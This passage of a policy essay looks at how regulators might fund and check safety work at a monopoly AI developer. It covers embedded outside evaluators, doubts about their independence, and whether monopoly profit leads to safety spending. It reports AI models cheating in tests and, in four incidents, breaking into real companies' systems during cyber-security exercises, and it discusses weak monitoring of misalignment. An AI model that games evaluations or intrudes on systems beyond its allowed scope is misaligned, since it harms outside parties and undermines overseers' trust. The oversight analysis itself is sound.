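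Everyday indicators still have some use, since an agent that attacks outside computers during an exercise is a warning of something worse. But nobody knows how much cutting the cheating rate from 4% to 1% reduces the chance of a catastrophe, and a regulator cannot set a sensible price for the improvement without that figure.

### Inspectors inside the company

If a regulator cannot pay for the result, it can require and fund the work, then check that the developer has done it. AI developers have begun to admit outside inspectors voluntarily. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed Anthropic's claim that there was a low risk of its models causing catastrophic harm by pursuing goals of their own. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) also gave low risk as their best guess, but mainly because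 the models' abilities were limited, not because of the company's safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

The reviewers relied entirely on the internal version of Anthropic's report, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. Examples missing from the public version still led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have supposed. A regulator that read only what a developer published could easily overestimate the developer's monitoring too.

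METR's later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which used much more of the company's private data, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. But it found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Such disagreement is useful to a regulator because a developer has an interest in deciding that it has not yet reached a threshold.

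Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six members, who work in the company's offices on its equipment. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The companies keep some control over what the inspectors publish.

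| Arrangement | What the inspectors can see | What the company can do to their report |
|---|---|---|
| METR's October review of Anthropic | Internal risk report only | Veto or redact it (Anthropic removed nothing) |
| METR's team at Anthropic | Similar to an employee's access | Require narrow redactions, but not veto it |
| Four assessors at OpenAI | A scope agreed with each | Redact confidential information and ask for delays |

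Some secrecy is reasonable, since a report on what a model knows about biological weapons could help someone build them. In its November review, METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the review's findings depended on the redacted material. Such disclosure lets readers know when evidence is missing, though they still have to trust METR's account of how much it matters.

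Preparing records for outside inspectors has already revealed one incident. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of cyber-security tests and found three cases in which its models had broken into real companies' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search had missed a set of records, which staff noticed in August while gathering material for METR's inspectors. Those records contained a fourth break-in, from January. The company then searched 481 million records and found no others as serious.

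Critics doubt that inspectors who depend on a company's goodwill can be independent. *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad, 2026) questions whether Anthropic's arrangement will create meaningful oversight. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that an independence standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of testing organisations, overlooks recent employment and pending job offers, and cannot stop an evaluator from softening its findings to be invited back. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess, but that rule does not address the access evaluators need for their work, which only the company can grant.

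A regulator could remove that dependence by choosing the inspectors, giving them a legal right of entry, and paying them from a levy on the developer's customers. In the example of the 100 units, the inspectors would confirm that the developer had run the tests and followed up on the results before the ring-fenced fund repaid it. They could not certify how much risk the tests had removed. They would also have to examine raw records, because the auditors who checked PG&E's written procedures missed serious problems with its pipelines.

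### Whether monopoly profit would pay for safety

Regulators could instead leave the developer's prices alone and hope that a rich monopoly will look after safety by itself, and there is a respectable argument for this. Suppose a piece of safety research costs 100 and would save each of four competing developers 40. None of them would pay for it alone, although together they would save 160. A monopoly serving the same customers would do the research because it would save the whole 160. It could also delay a model of doubtful safety by a month without losing customers to a rival. And it would bear all of the damage that a serious accident did to public trust in AI. Trout points out that in a competitive industry, one careless company's "AI Three Mile Island" would hurt the reputation of the careful ones too.

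However, a monopoly developer might not spend its extra profit on safety. PG&E earned far more than its allowed return while it postponed pipeline inspections, and a developer could likewise use the money to buy more chips or pay its shareholders. It would still ignore most of the harm to people who were not its customers, and its customers would find it harder to leave. Tsoy also analyses competition between several providers and finds that it lowers fees but leaves safety investment the same, because a provider's reward for making its model safer does not depend on its overall earnings. This result excludes catastrophes and shared research, so it does not refute the case for monopoly, but it does show that higher profits need not lead to more safety spending.

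The argument for monopoly profit is strongest when a regulator can take the profit away. Suppose the developer earns $20 billion a year more than its investors require. A one-month suspension for unsafe practices would cost it about $1.7 billion of this profit, so $100 million of testing would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of a suspension by six percentage points. The prospect of losing profit may have similarly encouraged the owners of profitable American reactors to avoid shutdowns. A strict price cap would weaken the threat of suspension because the developer would have less profit to lose.

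But the threat may not be believable. If hospitals and banks all relied on one developer, a regulator would hesitate to suspend its service, much as no government could let Thames Water stop supplying London. The regulator could make the threat more believable by suspending only the newest model and requiring the developer to keep an older one running. For a month, customers would have a less capable model and the developer would go without its largest source of income.
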